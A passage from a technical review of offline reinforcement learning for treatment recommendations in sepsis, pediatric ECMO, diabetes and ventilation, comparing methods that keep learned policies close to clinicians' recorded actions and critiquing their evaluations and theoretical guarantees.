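In *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022) wanted to recommend exact doses. The earlier scheme grouped doses into levels, and its highest vasopressor level ran from 0.45 to 189 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so a doctor could learn very little from a recommendation of "level 4". They trained deep deterministic policy gradient, with several of TD3's improvements, on MIMIC-III records of 19,633 patients with sepsis.

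Huang and colleagues found that the basic algorithm recommended small doses for the most severely ill patients, a fault they had also seen in earlier sepsis systems. One likely reason is that clinicians give the largest doses to the patients most likely to die, so a critic can wrongly attribute deaths to large doses. The researchers added a squared penalty to bring the actor's doses closer to those clinicians gave.

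Their penalty has an unusual delay, comparing the actor's dose for the next time step with the clinician's dose in the current one. They hoped this would prevent plain copying and discourage sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure swing dangerously. But some sudden changes are necessary. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and the clinician triples the dose, the delayed penalty still pulls the actor towards the old dose. When the dose stays the same from one step to the next, the delay has no effect and the penalty encourages plain copying.

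With the penalty, the policy's average doses rose with the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, as the clinicians' doses did. But the policy recommended more fluid than the clinicians gave, and it hardly ever recommended giving none.

Whether patients would benefit is much less clear. Huang and colleagues used a critic's scores to estimate the policy's value in 30 experiments, each with a different split of the data. Its score matched the clinicians', but a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored slightly higher than both. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation error. An evaluation that ranks withholding these treatments highest can't show whether the penalty improved care.

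They also compared mortality with the gap between the policy's doses and the clinicians'. Mortality was lowest where the doses matched. The no-treatment policy produced a similar pattern because patients who received little treatment tended to be less ill, so the result is weak support for the learned policy. Huang and colleagues don't report the penalty's weight, which also makes it hard to judge how much the penalty contributed to the policy's resemblance to clinicians.

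### Allowing only treatments with enough records

A support constraint works differently when clinicians are divided between doses of 0 and 10. Both doses are common, so both remain available, while a dose of 5 is uncommon and is excluded. The critic's estimates then determine which of the two is recommended. They may still favor the wrong one, but the data include outcomes for both, and even a slope of 20 can't push the recommendation past 10.

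Fujimoto and colleagues proposed such a method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in the paper that named extrapolation error. A generative model learns which actions are typical in each state and proposes n of them. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most a fixed amount, Φ, and BCQ takes the one the critic scores highest. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which takes the highest-scoring of all possible actions.

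The same restriction applies when the critic calculates its target, so the inflated score of an excluded dose can't spread back to earlier treatments.

A policy can stay within the data without repeating everything in it. In one test, the data came from an expert robot controller that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy controller, while behaviour cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly.

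Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simplified BCQ for a fixed list of actions. Their version estimates how often the data's source would choose each action and divides that share by the share of the most common action. The policy may use an action only if the result is above a threshold, τ. With invented shares for four treatments, it works like this:

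| Treatment | Clinicians' share | Share divided by the largest | Allowed at τ = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | Yes |
| C | 8% | 0.13 | No |
| D | 2% | 0.03 | No |

A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. On Atari games, this version beat the other offline methods it was compared with, but mostly by acting as a robust imitator. It matched or exceeded the player that produced the data when that player's random moves were left out.

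How well the constraint works depends on the estimate of what clinicians do, because an actor can stay within the estimated support and still choose actions outside the real one. BCQ also failed in Wang, Hunt and Zhou's four-cluster experiment because its generative model filled the gaps between the clusters, and most of its chosen actions fell there.

Sampling also softens the limit. The sepsis system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* draws eight candidate treatments from its language model, and the critic picks among them, preferring those on which its two estimates agree. A treatment with a probability of 2% has about a 15% chance of being among the eight, compared with about 8% if the system drew only four. If the critic wrongly ranks that treatment first, the system will recommend it whenever it is drawn.

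On 500 test patients, that system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where death is −1 and survival is 1. Ignoring discounting, this would mean about 11 more survivors per 100 patients, when only 15.2% of the group died. An improvement that large from adjusting fluids and vasopressors would be extraordinary, so the estimate needs to be confirmed with evidence other than old records.

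A treatment's share of clinicians' choices also doesn't reflect how much data it is based on. If only four records resemble a patient's state, a treatment that appears once has a share of 25% and passes most thresholds. Some methods therefore count examples instead.

### Heart-lung support with 78 children

Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) used counts in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*. ECMO is life support in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body when the heart or lungs fail. The data were very scarce, covering 78 children and just over 6,000 hours.

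Each hour, the policy decides whether to raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, its oxygen fraction, and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward combines hourly changes in physiological stability with penalties for neurological injury. The policy chooses actions directly from Q-values, which the system learns through repeated regression, a method called fitted Q-iteration. The system has no separate actor, but the same constraint could limit one.

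Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues sorted the hours into 100 clusters of similar patient states and counted how often clinicians made each choice in each cluster. A choice has support if its count reaches a threshold of 5, 10 or 15. Choices below the threshold keep the probability that clinicians gave them. The remaining probability goes to the supported choice with the highest Q-value.

The table applies this rule to a hypothetical cluster of 40 hours in which the Q-values are highest for raising the control. Forty hours is close to the average cluster size in the study, which trained on two-thirds of the children at a time.

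| Choice | Clinicians | Policy, threshold 5 | Policy, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 31 hours (77.5%) | 0% | 77.5% |
| Raise | 6 hours (15%) | 92.5% | 15% |
| Lower | 3 hours (7.5%) | 7.5% | 7.5% |

At a threshold of 10, only one choice has support, so the policy reproduces the clinicians' frequencies and the Q-values have no effect. When data are few, a support constraint prevents the policy from improving on practice in many states. At a threshold of 5, six hours of data are enough to override what clinicians did in 31 hours. All six could come from one child, because the rule counts hours rather than patients.

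The study compared the constrained policies with unconstrained fitted Q-iteration and with a model trained only to imitate clinicians:

| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
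| Imitation only | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

The threshold of 5 cut disagreement by 71% compared with the unconstrained policy, but it kept only about 31% of that policy's estimated gain over imitation. How much real benefit was lost is unknown, because the estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains another set of Q-values on the same records and can make the same extrapolation errors. The unconstrained policy's value may be overestimated, since it disagreed with clinicians in about two-thirds of decisions and the records held little data on many of its choices.

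The balance score combines estimated value and agreement into one number, rescaled to the best and worst results in the comparison. Because it rewards agreement, a high score is not independent evidence of safety. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither measure establishes that a policy is safe or beneficial, and they call for prospective testing and evaluation at other hospitals before any clinical use.

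### Choosing how strict to be

Each of these methods has at least one setting that moves the policy between copying clinicians and following the critic.

| Method | Closer to copying | Closer to following the critic |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Lower α | Higher α |
| BCQ with sampled actions | Fewer samples, smaller adjustments | More samples, larger adjustments |
| BCQ with a fixed list | τ near 1 | τ near 0 |
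| Count threshold | Higher minimum count | Lower minimum count |

Fujimoto and Gu could test their choice of α by running the robots. Results barely changed for values between 2 and 3, but were worse on some tasks at 1 and 4. A hospital can't run that experiment on patients, and there is no particular reason to expect a value that works for walking robots to work for vasopressors.

Agreement with clinicians is easy to measure from records, but choosing the limit that maximizes it can favor a worse treatment. Suppose 60% of clinicians give treatment A in a certain patient state and 40% give B, and B saves more lives. Always recommending A gives 60% agreement and always recommending B gives 40%, so a developer who tunes for agreement will tighten the limit until the policy recommends A. Ranked by agreement alone, the ECMO policies fall in exact order of strictness, with pure imitation first.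 SRL-RNN was an exception, since its agreement peaked at a middle weight, but even there a policy still got no credit for recommending a better treatment that most doctors hadn't chosen.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports three measures of agreement with clinicians: how often the policy chooses the clinician's action, how much probability it gives that action, and how far its action probabilities differ overall from the clinicians'. None of the three depends on what happened to the patient, so even together they don't measure outcomes.

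Tuning for estimated value alone would select the unconstrained ECMO policy, whose estimate is the least trustworthy. Sun and Tang therefore also considered effective sample size when they chose among eight BCQ thresholds for sepsis, each trained with five random seeds. Effective sample size is roughly the number of patient records that contribute meaningfully to an estimate. Estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew.

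Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size and chose the policy with the highest estimated value among those that met it. For one-hour time steps evaluated on one-hour data, the minimum was 40, from about 2,750 validation stays. They chose these cutoffs by hand and acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The cutoff also indirectly requires some agreement with clinicians, because more records are usable when a policy acts like the clinicians who produced them. Even so, the selected policies distributed treatments very differently from clinicians, which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical usefulness.

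## How can clinicians' actions shape the critic itself?

Most published systems that learn from clinicians' actions put the clinician term in the actor's objective, as Wang and colleagues did in SRL-RNN. Their critic still learns only from rewards and its own value estimates for later steps. Other designs use clinicians' actions to change what the critic learns, by altering the reward, the target for the next step or the Q-values. Several of these systems have no separate actor and recommend the treatment with the highest Q-value, but the same kind of critic could train an actor.

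### Why the placement matters

A treatment's Q-value includes everything that follows it, so penalising a treatment in the critic also lowers the scores of earlier treatments that lead to it. Suppose treatments A and B are both common today. After B, the best option is a common treatment worth 85. After A, the policy can choose between a common treatment worth 80 and a rare one that the critic scores at 95, perhaps wrongly.

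With a 12-point penalty in the actor's objective, the actor still chooses the rare treatment at the second step, by 83 to 80. The critic's score for that treatment remains 95, so A's target today is 0.99 × 95 = 94.05, against 84.15 for B, and the actor chooses A. Subtracting the 12 points from the critic's score instead lowers A's target to 0.99 × 83 = 82.17, and the actor chooses B.

An actor-side penalty of more than 15 points would also have led to B, because it would have made the actor give up the rare treatment at the second step. A term in the actor's objective corrects the current decision, but it affects the value of earlier decisions only if it is strong enough to change the actor's later choices.

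The critic-side version has its own drawbacks. The 83 no longer estimates how patients will fare, and a doctor who saw it couldn't separate expected survival from clinicians' habits. Mistakes also affect more decisions, because if the rare treatment really were worth 95, the critic would undervalue every treatment that leads to it.

### A reward for staying near the records

In offline learning, a reward for agreeing with clinicians is useful only if it distinguishes between recorded decisions. A bonus each time the policy matches the clinician would not do this, because clinicians chose every treatment in the records and every record would earn the same bonus.

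Geometric pessimism, the method in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, does this by penalising records that have few close neighbours. It treats each patient state and the treatment given in it as a single point, and measures the average distance to the ten nearest points in the data. The 30% of records with the closest neighbours keep their full reward. For the rest, the reward falls with U, a standardised measure of the extra distance:

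r′ = r − λU × (2 − 1.5/(1 + U))

Here λ scales the penalty, which is 1.25λ for a record with U = 1 and 6.8λ for one with U = 4. All the penalties can be computed once, before training starts. The critic then learns by implicit Q-learning, which needs scores only for recorded treatments.

The distance depends on both the patient and the treatment, so a standard dose given to an unusual patient also loses reward. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the rewards of treatments in the records, but the paper's mathematical guarantee is for a slightly different method that subtracts it from the Q-values of treatments outside the records.

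The sepsis results on MIMIC-III were mixed:

| | Implicit Q-learning | With geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Critic's score for the policy's choice, minus its score for the clinician's | −0.017 | +0.014 |

A penalty on unfamiliar decisions made the policy agree with clinicians less often overall. The paper interprets this as active improvement because the score difference became positive. But each critic scored its own policy, and the two critics had learned from different rewards, so the difference is poor evidence that patients would do better. The closer match at the end of the stay is also hard to interpret, because the last steps include those of patients who died, and for some of them a match could mean that the policy copied the withdrawal of treatment.

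### Inferring what clinicians were aiming for

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the usual problem around. It looks for a reward that would make the clinicians' recorded choices look good. Yu and colleagues tried this on ventilation and sedation in 2019, a year before their supervised actor-critic system. They had built a reward from seven components with guidance from hospital clinicians, but nobody knew how much weight each component deserved. Their program searched for the weights by repeating four steps:

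1. Choose a set of weights.
2. Learn Q-values for the resulting reward.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded choices would be if clinicians picked each treatment with a probability proportional to e^(αQ).
4. Change the weights slightly, favouring changes that make the recorded choices more probable.

If two treatments have Q-values of 1 and 2 and α is 1, the model gives the second a 73% probability. Weights that widen the gap to 3 raise this to 95%, so those weights fit better if clinicians usually chose the second treatment.

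The resulting policy matched the clinicians' combined choice of ventilation and sedation in 53.9% of test decisions. A policy with seven equal weights matched 53.5%, even though the inferred weights were far from equal. Very different rewards can therefore explain the same choices about equally well, and agreement can't establish which one the clinicians had in mind. (Not every reward will do: three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24%.)

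The largest inferred weight, 0.28, went to a term for remaining on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues describe this term as a penalty for each additional hour, but their printed formula adds it to the reward, which would make staying on the ventilator desirable. That would fit the records, because clinicians most often chose to leave the ventilator on.

The method also did poorly at separating good care from poor care. Yu and colleagues classed an admission as expert care if the patient needed the breathing tube only once and passed the tests of breathing without the ventilator. Their policy matched 44.5% of clinicians' sedation choices in those admissions, compared with 63.4% in admissions where patients needed the tube more than once.

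*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) addresses this kind of problem by adding information about deaths to the reward. A decision-tree model identified blood oxygen pressure and clotting time as strongly linked to mortality. Inverse reinforcement learning then weighted these two measurements together with standard signs of sepsis. Estimated mortality was 17.2% with a reward based only on blood pressure and lactate, 11.3% when the reward also included the two measurements, and 14.5% for clinicians.

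The choice of reward thus changed the estimate by almost six points, about twice the claimed advantage over clinicians. A measurement that predicts death also isn't always a good target for treatment. For example, slow clotting can be a sign of a failing liver, and correcting the clotting time wouldn't repair the liver.

### A discriminator as the source of reward

A discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish clinicians' decisions from the policy's. Its score becomes the reward, so the policy gets more reward for decisions that look like a clinician's. Suppose the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of decisions from both, and in a certain state clinicians give a dose 60% of the time while the policy gives it 20%. The ideal score for that dose is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The score falls as the policy gives the dose more often, and reaches 0.5 when the two frequencies match.

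This differs from behaviour cloning because the critic adds up future scores, so a policy can learn to avoid a decision that looks normal at the time but leads to states where the policy no longer acts like a clinician. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) describes a version in which the discriminator scores the state a treatment is likely to produce, on the view that clinicians choose treatments by considering what will happen next.

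A single discriminator rewards the policy for any choice clinicians commonly make, whether or not it helped the patient. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) therefore used two in their method, ACIL, described in *Adversarial Cooperative Imitation Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. One rewards the policy for resembling the treatment of patients who survived, and the other rewards it for differing from the treatment of patients who died. This gives outcomes at least some influence over which treatments the policy imitates.

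But a patient can die after excellent care or survive a poor decision. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that sorting whole hospital stays by outcome can label similar treatments as both good and bad, so it judges each step separately. For sepsis, a step gets one point for each sign that the patient worsened by the next step: a higher SOFA score, lactate rising above 2, and mean blood pressure falling below 65. The program groups similar patient states and flags a step as poor if its points exceed the average for its group.

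Perera and colleagues then train a good policy, a poor policy and a half-and-half mixture of the two. They use all three to learn a reward that ranks the good policy first, the mixture second and the poor policy last. Q-learning on this reward produces the final recommendations, which can differ from anything the discriminators were given.

The flagging rule only partly solves the problem the paper identified. It compares each step's result with the group's average instead of comparing the average results of different treatments. Two similar patients could receive the same dose, and the rule would flag only the one who happened to get worse.

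The sepsis policy's estimated mortality was 11.9%, compared with 17.3% for ACIL and 21.4% for the clinicians. In diabetes, an estimated 58.2% of patients finished treatment with high blood sugar under the learned policy, compared with 73.6% under clinicians. The sepsis policy overlapped with so few of the recorded decisions that its effective sample size was 860 out of 37,915, or about 2%. The gap of nearly ten percentage points between its estimated mortality and the clinicians' needs much stronger support than that.

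### Using the clinician's next treatment in the target

The critic's target normally includes the score of the treatment that the policy would give next. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, replaced that treatment with the one the clinician actually gave, but only for patients with mild sepsis. For a patient with a SOFA score below 5, their system, WD3QNE, uses

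target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the recorded next treatment. For sicker patients it uses a weighted average of two estimates of the best next treatment's value.

If the clinician's next dose scores 80 and the highest-scoring dose 95, the ordinary target is 94.05 and the clinician-based one is 79.2. As in batch-constrained Q-learning, inflated scores can no longer spread backwards through these steps. The policy can still differ from the clinician, because it recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value. In mild cases, that value now estimates the outcome if clinicians took over after that treatment.

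Wu and colleagues limit the rule to mild cases because they don't think clinicians are equally reliable with all patients. Earlier research had found higher survival in mild sepsis when doctors' choices were closer to a learned policy's, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors treat such patients well. They argue that the best treatment for severe sepsis is less settled, so there is less expertise to use. But limiting the rule leaves the sickest patients without its protection. The average SOFA score in their data was 6.3, so the rule did not apply to a typical patient, and they acknowledge that extrapolation errors can still occur.

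The system's estimated survival rate was 97.81%, compared with 97.49% without the clinician-based target and 83.26% for clinicians. On 1,500 patients from a second database, the estimates were 95.83% with the target and 94.62% without it. Using clinicians' next treatments in the target therefore accounts for only a small part of the claimed improvement. The whole improvement is hard to believe, since it would mean preventing about 87% of deaths.

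### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual reward and target and added a penalty to the critic's training objective. For a recorded treatment *a*, the penalty is

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The sum covers every available treatment a′. The first term, the log-sum-exp, smoothly approximates the highest score, so the penalty is large when another treatment scores well above the recorded one. Training minimises this penalty plus half the squared TD error.

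Suppose the recorded dose has a score of 1, an unrecorded dose has a score of 3, and α is 1. The log-sum-exp is log(e¹ + e³) = 3.13, so the penalty is 2.13. How hard it pushes on each score depends on the softmax weights, which are each dose's share of e¹ + e³:

| | Recorded dose | Unrecorded dose |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 |
| Softmax weight | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Push from the log-sum-exp | −0.12 | −0.88 |
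| Push from the recorded dose's own term | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.88 | −0.88 |

With a step size of 0.1, the scores move to 1.088 and 2.912. The push weakens to 0.5 when the scores are equal and to 0.12 when the recorded dose leads by 2 points. The TD error keeps the recorded dose's score from rising indefinitely, because the score also has to fit what happened to patients who received that dose.

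Like the clinician term in an actor's objective, the penalty does not depend on the patient's outcome. It is the negative logarithm of the recorded treatment's softmax weight, which is the cross-entropy that behaviour cloning minimises. If clinicians gave treatment A to 90% of patients in a state and treatment B to 10%, the penalty alone would put A's score 2.2 points above B's, even if B saved more lives. That gap is small if survival is scored from 0 to 100, but exceeds the whole range if it is scored from −1 to 1.

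Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the critic's average score for the policy's treatments does not exceed their true value. Individual scores can still be too high. If the policy gave A and B half the time each, a version of the penalty that uses the policy's own frequencies would lower B's score by 4α and raise A's by 0.44α, so the average would fall by about 1.8α. With more records, a smaller α is enough for the guarantee.

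Unlike batch-constrained Q-learning, conservative Q-learning also needs no separate model of the clinician policy. It did especially well on data from sources of mixed quality. On a simulated walking robot, with data from both an expert and a random controller, it scored 91.1, while behaviour cloning scored 0.7 and the best of the other offline methods scored 2.7. When all the data came from one controller, its advantage was usually small.

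### When the common choice is a poor one

The method can still fail on mixed data if too much of the data is bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two robot tasks as the share of random actions in the data rose. To address this, the paper lets the policy depart further from the recorded behaviour, up to a tolerance the designer sets.

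Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, studied a medical version of the problem using records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit a doctor could leave the treatment unchanged, adjust a dose or start one of ten kinds of drug. The usual target for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 7%, but doctors made no change in 51.2% of the visits where patients were above it. Some of those decisions may have been right for the patient, but Nambiar and colleagues suspect that short appointments and limited expertise explain many of them.

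They addressed this by resampling the records before training. In the strongest version, every treatment appears equally often, which made the rarest treatment about 776 times as frequent as before and cut the most common one to 12% of its original frequency. The penalty then no longer favours "no change" just because it is common, and the outcomes recorded after each treatment stay the same.

| | Agreement with doctors | Intensified treatment when HbA1c was above 7% | Estimated value | Followed the rule against starting a sulphonylurea after age 70 |
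|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.74 | 98.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.65 | 98.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.53 | 98.4% |
| Conservative Q-learning, equal resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.72 | 93.1% |
| Q-learning with no penalty | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.06 | 93.1% |

With α at 1, the system intensified treatment even less often than the doctors did, so it had learned their inertia as well as their caution. Lowering α to 0.1 corrected much of this and barely affected how often the system broke the safety rule, which concerns a class of drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Resampling corrected more of the inertia, but the system then broke the rule as often as Q-learning with no penalty. Nambiar and colleagues also tested a filter that removes forbidden treatments before the system chooses.

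The rarest treatment made up 0.01% of visits, or about 80 visits in the training data. Resampling copies each of these visits hundreds of times, which makes the treatment appear more common in the critic's training data, but its estimated effect still depends on the same 80 visits. The copying therefore partly defeats the purpose of a penalty meant to discourage treatments with little data.

The case for resampling is weaker in sepsis. In the MIMIC-III records, clinicians most often chose the lowest level of both fluids and vasopressors (27.1% of decisions). Equal resampling raised the estimated value from 0.175 to 0.210, compared with 0.095 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The gain is uncertain because the results had standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.035 across three random splits of the data.

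Resampling also made the system recommend the highest doses of both treatments more often. In diabetes, a blood-sugar target gave some independent reason to think that doctors were doing too little. The sepsis records contain no comparable sign that low doses were a mistake. Low doses may be common because many patients need little treatment.

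## What does closeness to clinicians guarantee?

SRL-RNN, TD3+BC and the ventilator system of Yu, Ren and Dong all train an actor on a weighted sum of estimated value and closeness to recorded actions. None of them has a theorem that bounds harm to patients. The weight changes the balance between value and closeness during training, but it doesn't determine how far the finished actor will be from clinicians, and a proof has to start from that distance.

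### From one decision to a whole stay

A convenient measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, clinicians might give three treatments to 60%, 30% and 10% of patients in some state, while the policy gives them to 63%, 32% and 5%. The differences are 3, 2 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is half of 10 points, or 0.05. Below, *d* is the largest distance in any state.

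Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use an argument called coupling to extend such a distance from one decision to many. Imagine treating the same patient twice, once by the clinicians' probabilities and once by the policy's, with every chance event the same both times. It is possible to pair the random choices so that the two treatments differ with probability *d* at most. As long as the treatments match, the two courses are identical. Over H decisions they all match with probability at least (1 − d)^H, so

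probability that the courses diverge ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H

A patient's outcome can change only if the course diverges, so the same number limits the change in mortality, in either direction.

| Largest distance, d | 18 decisions | 80 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 points | 98 points |
| 0.01 | 17 points | 55 points |
| 0.001 | 1.8 points | 7.7 points |

Eighteen decisions are three days of four-hour steps. Sun and Tang use records of up to 80 hours, which makes 80 decisions at one-hour steps, and they note that finer steps give a policy more opportunities to diverge from clinicians. (The columns are not quite comparable, because doses change less often in one hour than in four, so *d* may be smaller too.)

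A limit of 60 percentage points is almost useless. About 5.9% of the patients in Sun and Tang's cohort died, so a policy within 0.05 of their clinicians could have a mortality rate anywhere from 0 to 66%. To keep the change in mortality to 1 point over 18 decisions, *d* would have to be about 0.0006, or one departure in roughly 1,800 decisions. A policy that close to clinicians also could not save more than one extra patient in 100.

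### How much each departure matters

The coupling bound treats every departure as potentially fatal. Most are probably much less serious, and a result usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), the performance-difference identity, takes their size into account. It uses the advantage of a treatment, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the patient gets treatment *a* now and clinicians take over afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total if clinicians also make the present decision. Then

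value of the policy − value of the clinicians = the average of A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …

The average is over patients whom the policy treats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an exact accounting. Each advantage equals the reward at that step plus the discounted next value of V, minus the current value of V. When the terms are added up, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the policy's total reward minus V at the start.

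If no departure lowers survival by more than *u* points, the total loss is at most *u* × *d* × *H*. With *d* = 0.05, *H* = 18 decisions and *u* = 2 points, that limit is 1.8 points instead of 60. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proves a bound of the same form and explains that *u* is small when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. A doctor can often compensate for slightly too much fluid at the next decision, but stopping a vasopressor in severe shock may leave much less room for recovery.

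The difficulty is finding *u*. For common treatments, the clinicians' Q-values can be estimated from outcomes in the records, but estimates for rare treatments have the same extrapolation error that made closeness necessary.

The identity also averages over states that the policy reaches, while the records contain states that clinicians reached. Schulman and colleagues prove that a developer can use the old policy's states after subtracting an allowance:

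allowance = 4γd²A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the size of the largest advantage. With γ at 0.99 and *d* at 0.05, the allowance is 99 times A_max. Much of this comes from allowing for treatment that never ends. Adding up the per-step bounds in the proof for only 18 steps gives about 1.2 times A_max. If the largest advantage is 10 points, the gain on the recorded states would then have to be more than about 12 points to guarantee any improvement. The guarantee also assumes that the advantages are exactly right.

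Schulman and colleagues did not use the guaranteed version in practice because the theoretical penalty would have made each update very small. They limited the average distance between policies over the visited states instead of the largest distance in any state, and described this as a heuristic. Medical studies also usually report average agreement, which may be high even if there is a state in which the policy almost never does what clinicians do.

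### Why one recommended dose can be far from varied practice

Many actors always recommend the same treatment in the same state. If clinicians' choices vary in that state, the distance between them and such an actor is 1 minus the share of clinicians who give the recommended treatment. For example, if 60% of clinicians give the most common treatment, an actor that always recommends it is at a distance of 0.4. Over 18 such decisions, the coupling bound exceeds 99.9 points.

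A large *d* means that closeness to clinicians can't show a policy to be safe. It isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous, because an ordinary doctor who always gave the most popular treatment would also get a large *d*.

The problem is worse for exact doses because, if clinicians' doses vary continuously, the chance of matching one exactly is zero and *d* is 1. Sorting doses into levels reduces *d*, but only by treating different doses within a level as identical, even at the highest vasopressor level, which covers a very wide range. TD3+BC instead penalizes the squared distance between the policy's doses and the clinicians' doses. A small squared distance limits harm only if similar doses have similar effects, which would need separate evidence.

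Mixing the actor's policy with the clinicians' can make *d* as small as desired, however bad the actor is. Kakade and Langford followed the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise, which keeps *d* at α or less. To guarantee a change of at most 1 point over 18 decisions, the actor would make about one decision in 1,800, chosen at random, and clinicians would make the rest as usual.

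### When small errors accumulate

A policy's error rate on recorded states describes how it behaves in the kinds of states that clinicians' actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why this error rate can be misleading. A policy's mistakes affect which states it faces next, and it may have learned nothing about those states.

Suppose a policy departs from clinicians in 1% of recorded states, and that its first departure puts the patient in a condition the records don't cover, after which it gets every decision wrong. Over 18 decisions, it would make about 1.6 mistakes per patient on average, compared with 0.18 if errors did not accumulate. Roughly one patient in six would be affected, with an average of nearly ten mistakes each.

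In general, a learner with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can make as many as εH² mistakes over H decisions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. With a 5% error rate and 18 decisions, the limit is 16.2 mistakes.

The limit is lower for mortality because it is a single final outcome. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound, which is proportional to the product of the range of the total reward, the number of decisions (H) and the error rate (ε). The bound follows from a coupling argument. Until the policy first departs from what clinicians would do, the patient is still in a state that clinicians would have reached, so the recorded error rate applies. The chance of ever departing is therefore at most εH. With 18 decisions,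 this limits the change in mortality to 18 percentage points at an error rate of 1% and 90 points at 5%. Average error on recorded states therefore limits the change in mortality, though weakly, but it doesn't limit how badly the policy treats patients after the first departure.

A lemma in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) gives a similar limit on how far the mix of visited states can shift. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 198 times the average distance between the policies. The largest possible shift on this scale is 2, so the limit is informative only when the average distance is below about 1%.

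It is less clear how much errors accumulate in practice. Foster and colleagues proved that imitation trained with a logarithmic loss, the kind SRL-RNN uses for its clinician term, need not get worse with longer tasks. The result assumes that the total reward has a fixed range and that the model can represent the expert exactly, and it is cleanest for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not perform worse on longer tasks.

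Clinicians fit these conditions poorly. If an expert is consistent, doubling the number of recorded courses roughly halves the error. For an expert whose actions vary, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a limit on the error that falls only with the square root of that number, so halving it takes about four times as many courses. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitators that could observe only part of the situation, much like a model that sees only the chart, and found that their performance depended strongly on the length of the task. It suggests that the main cause may be the model's inability to represent the expert, rather than a lack of examples.

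Continuous actions such as exact doses make the worst case much worse. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), error grows at most quadratically with the number of decisions for discrete actions but can grow exponentially for continuous ones. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H decisions, or 262,144 for 18 decisions. Longer recordings wouldn't prevent this, according to a proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). These are constructed worst cases, and the body's own regulation may correct many small dosing errors, but a low average squared error can't rule out such growth.

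Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy runs, an expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and training continues on the old and new examples together. Using DAgger with patients would mean letting an unfinished policy treat them, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

### Following clinicians where records are few

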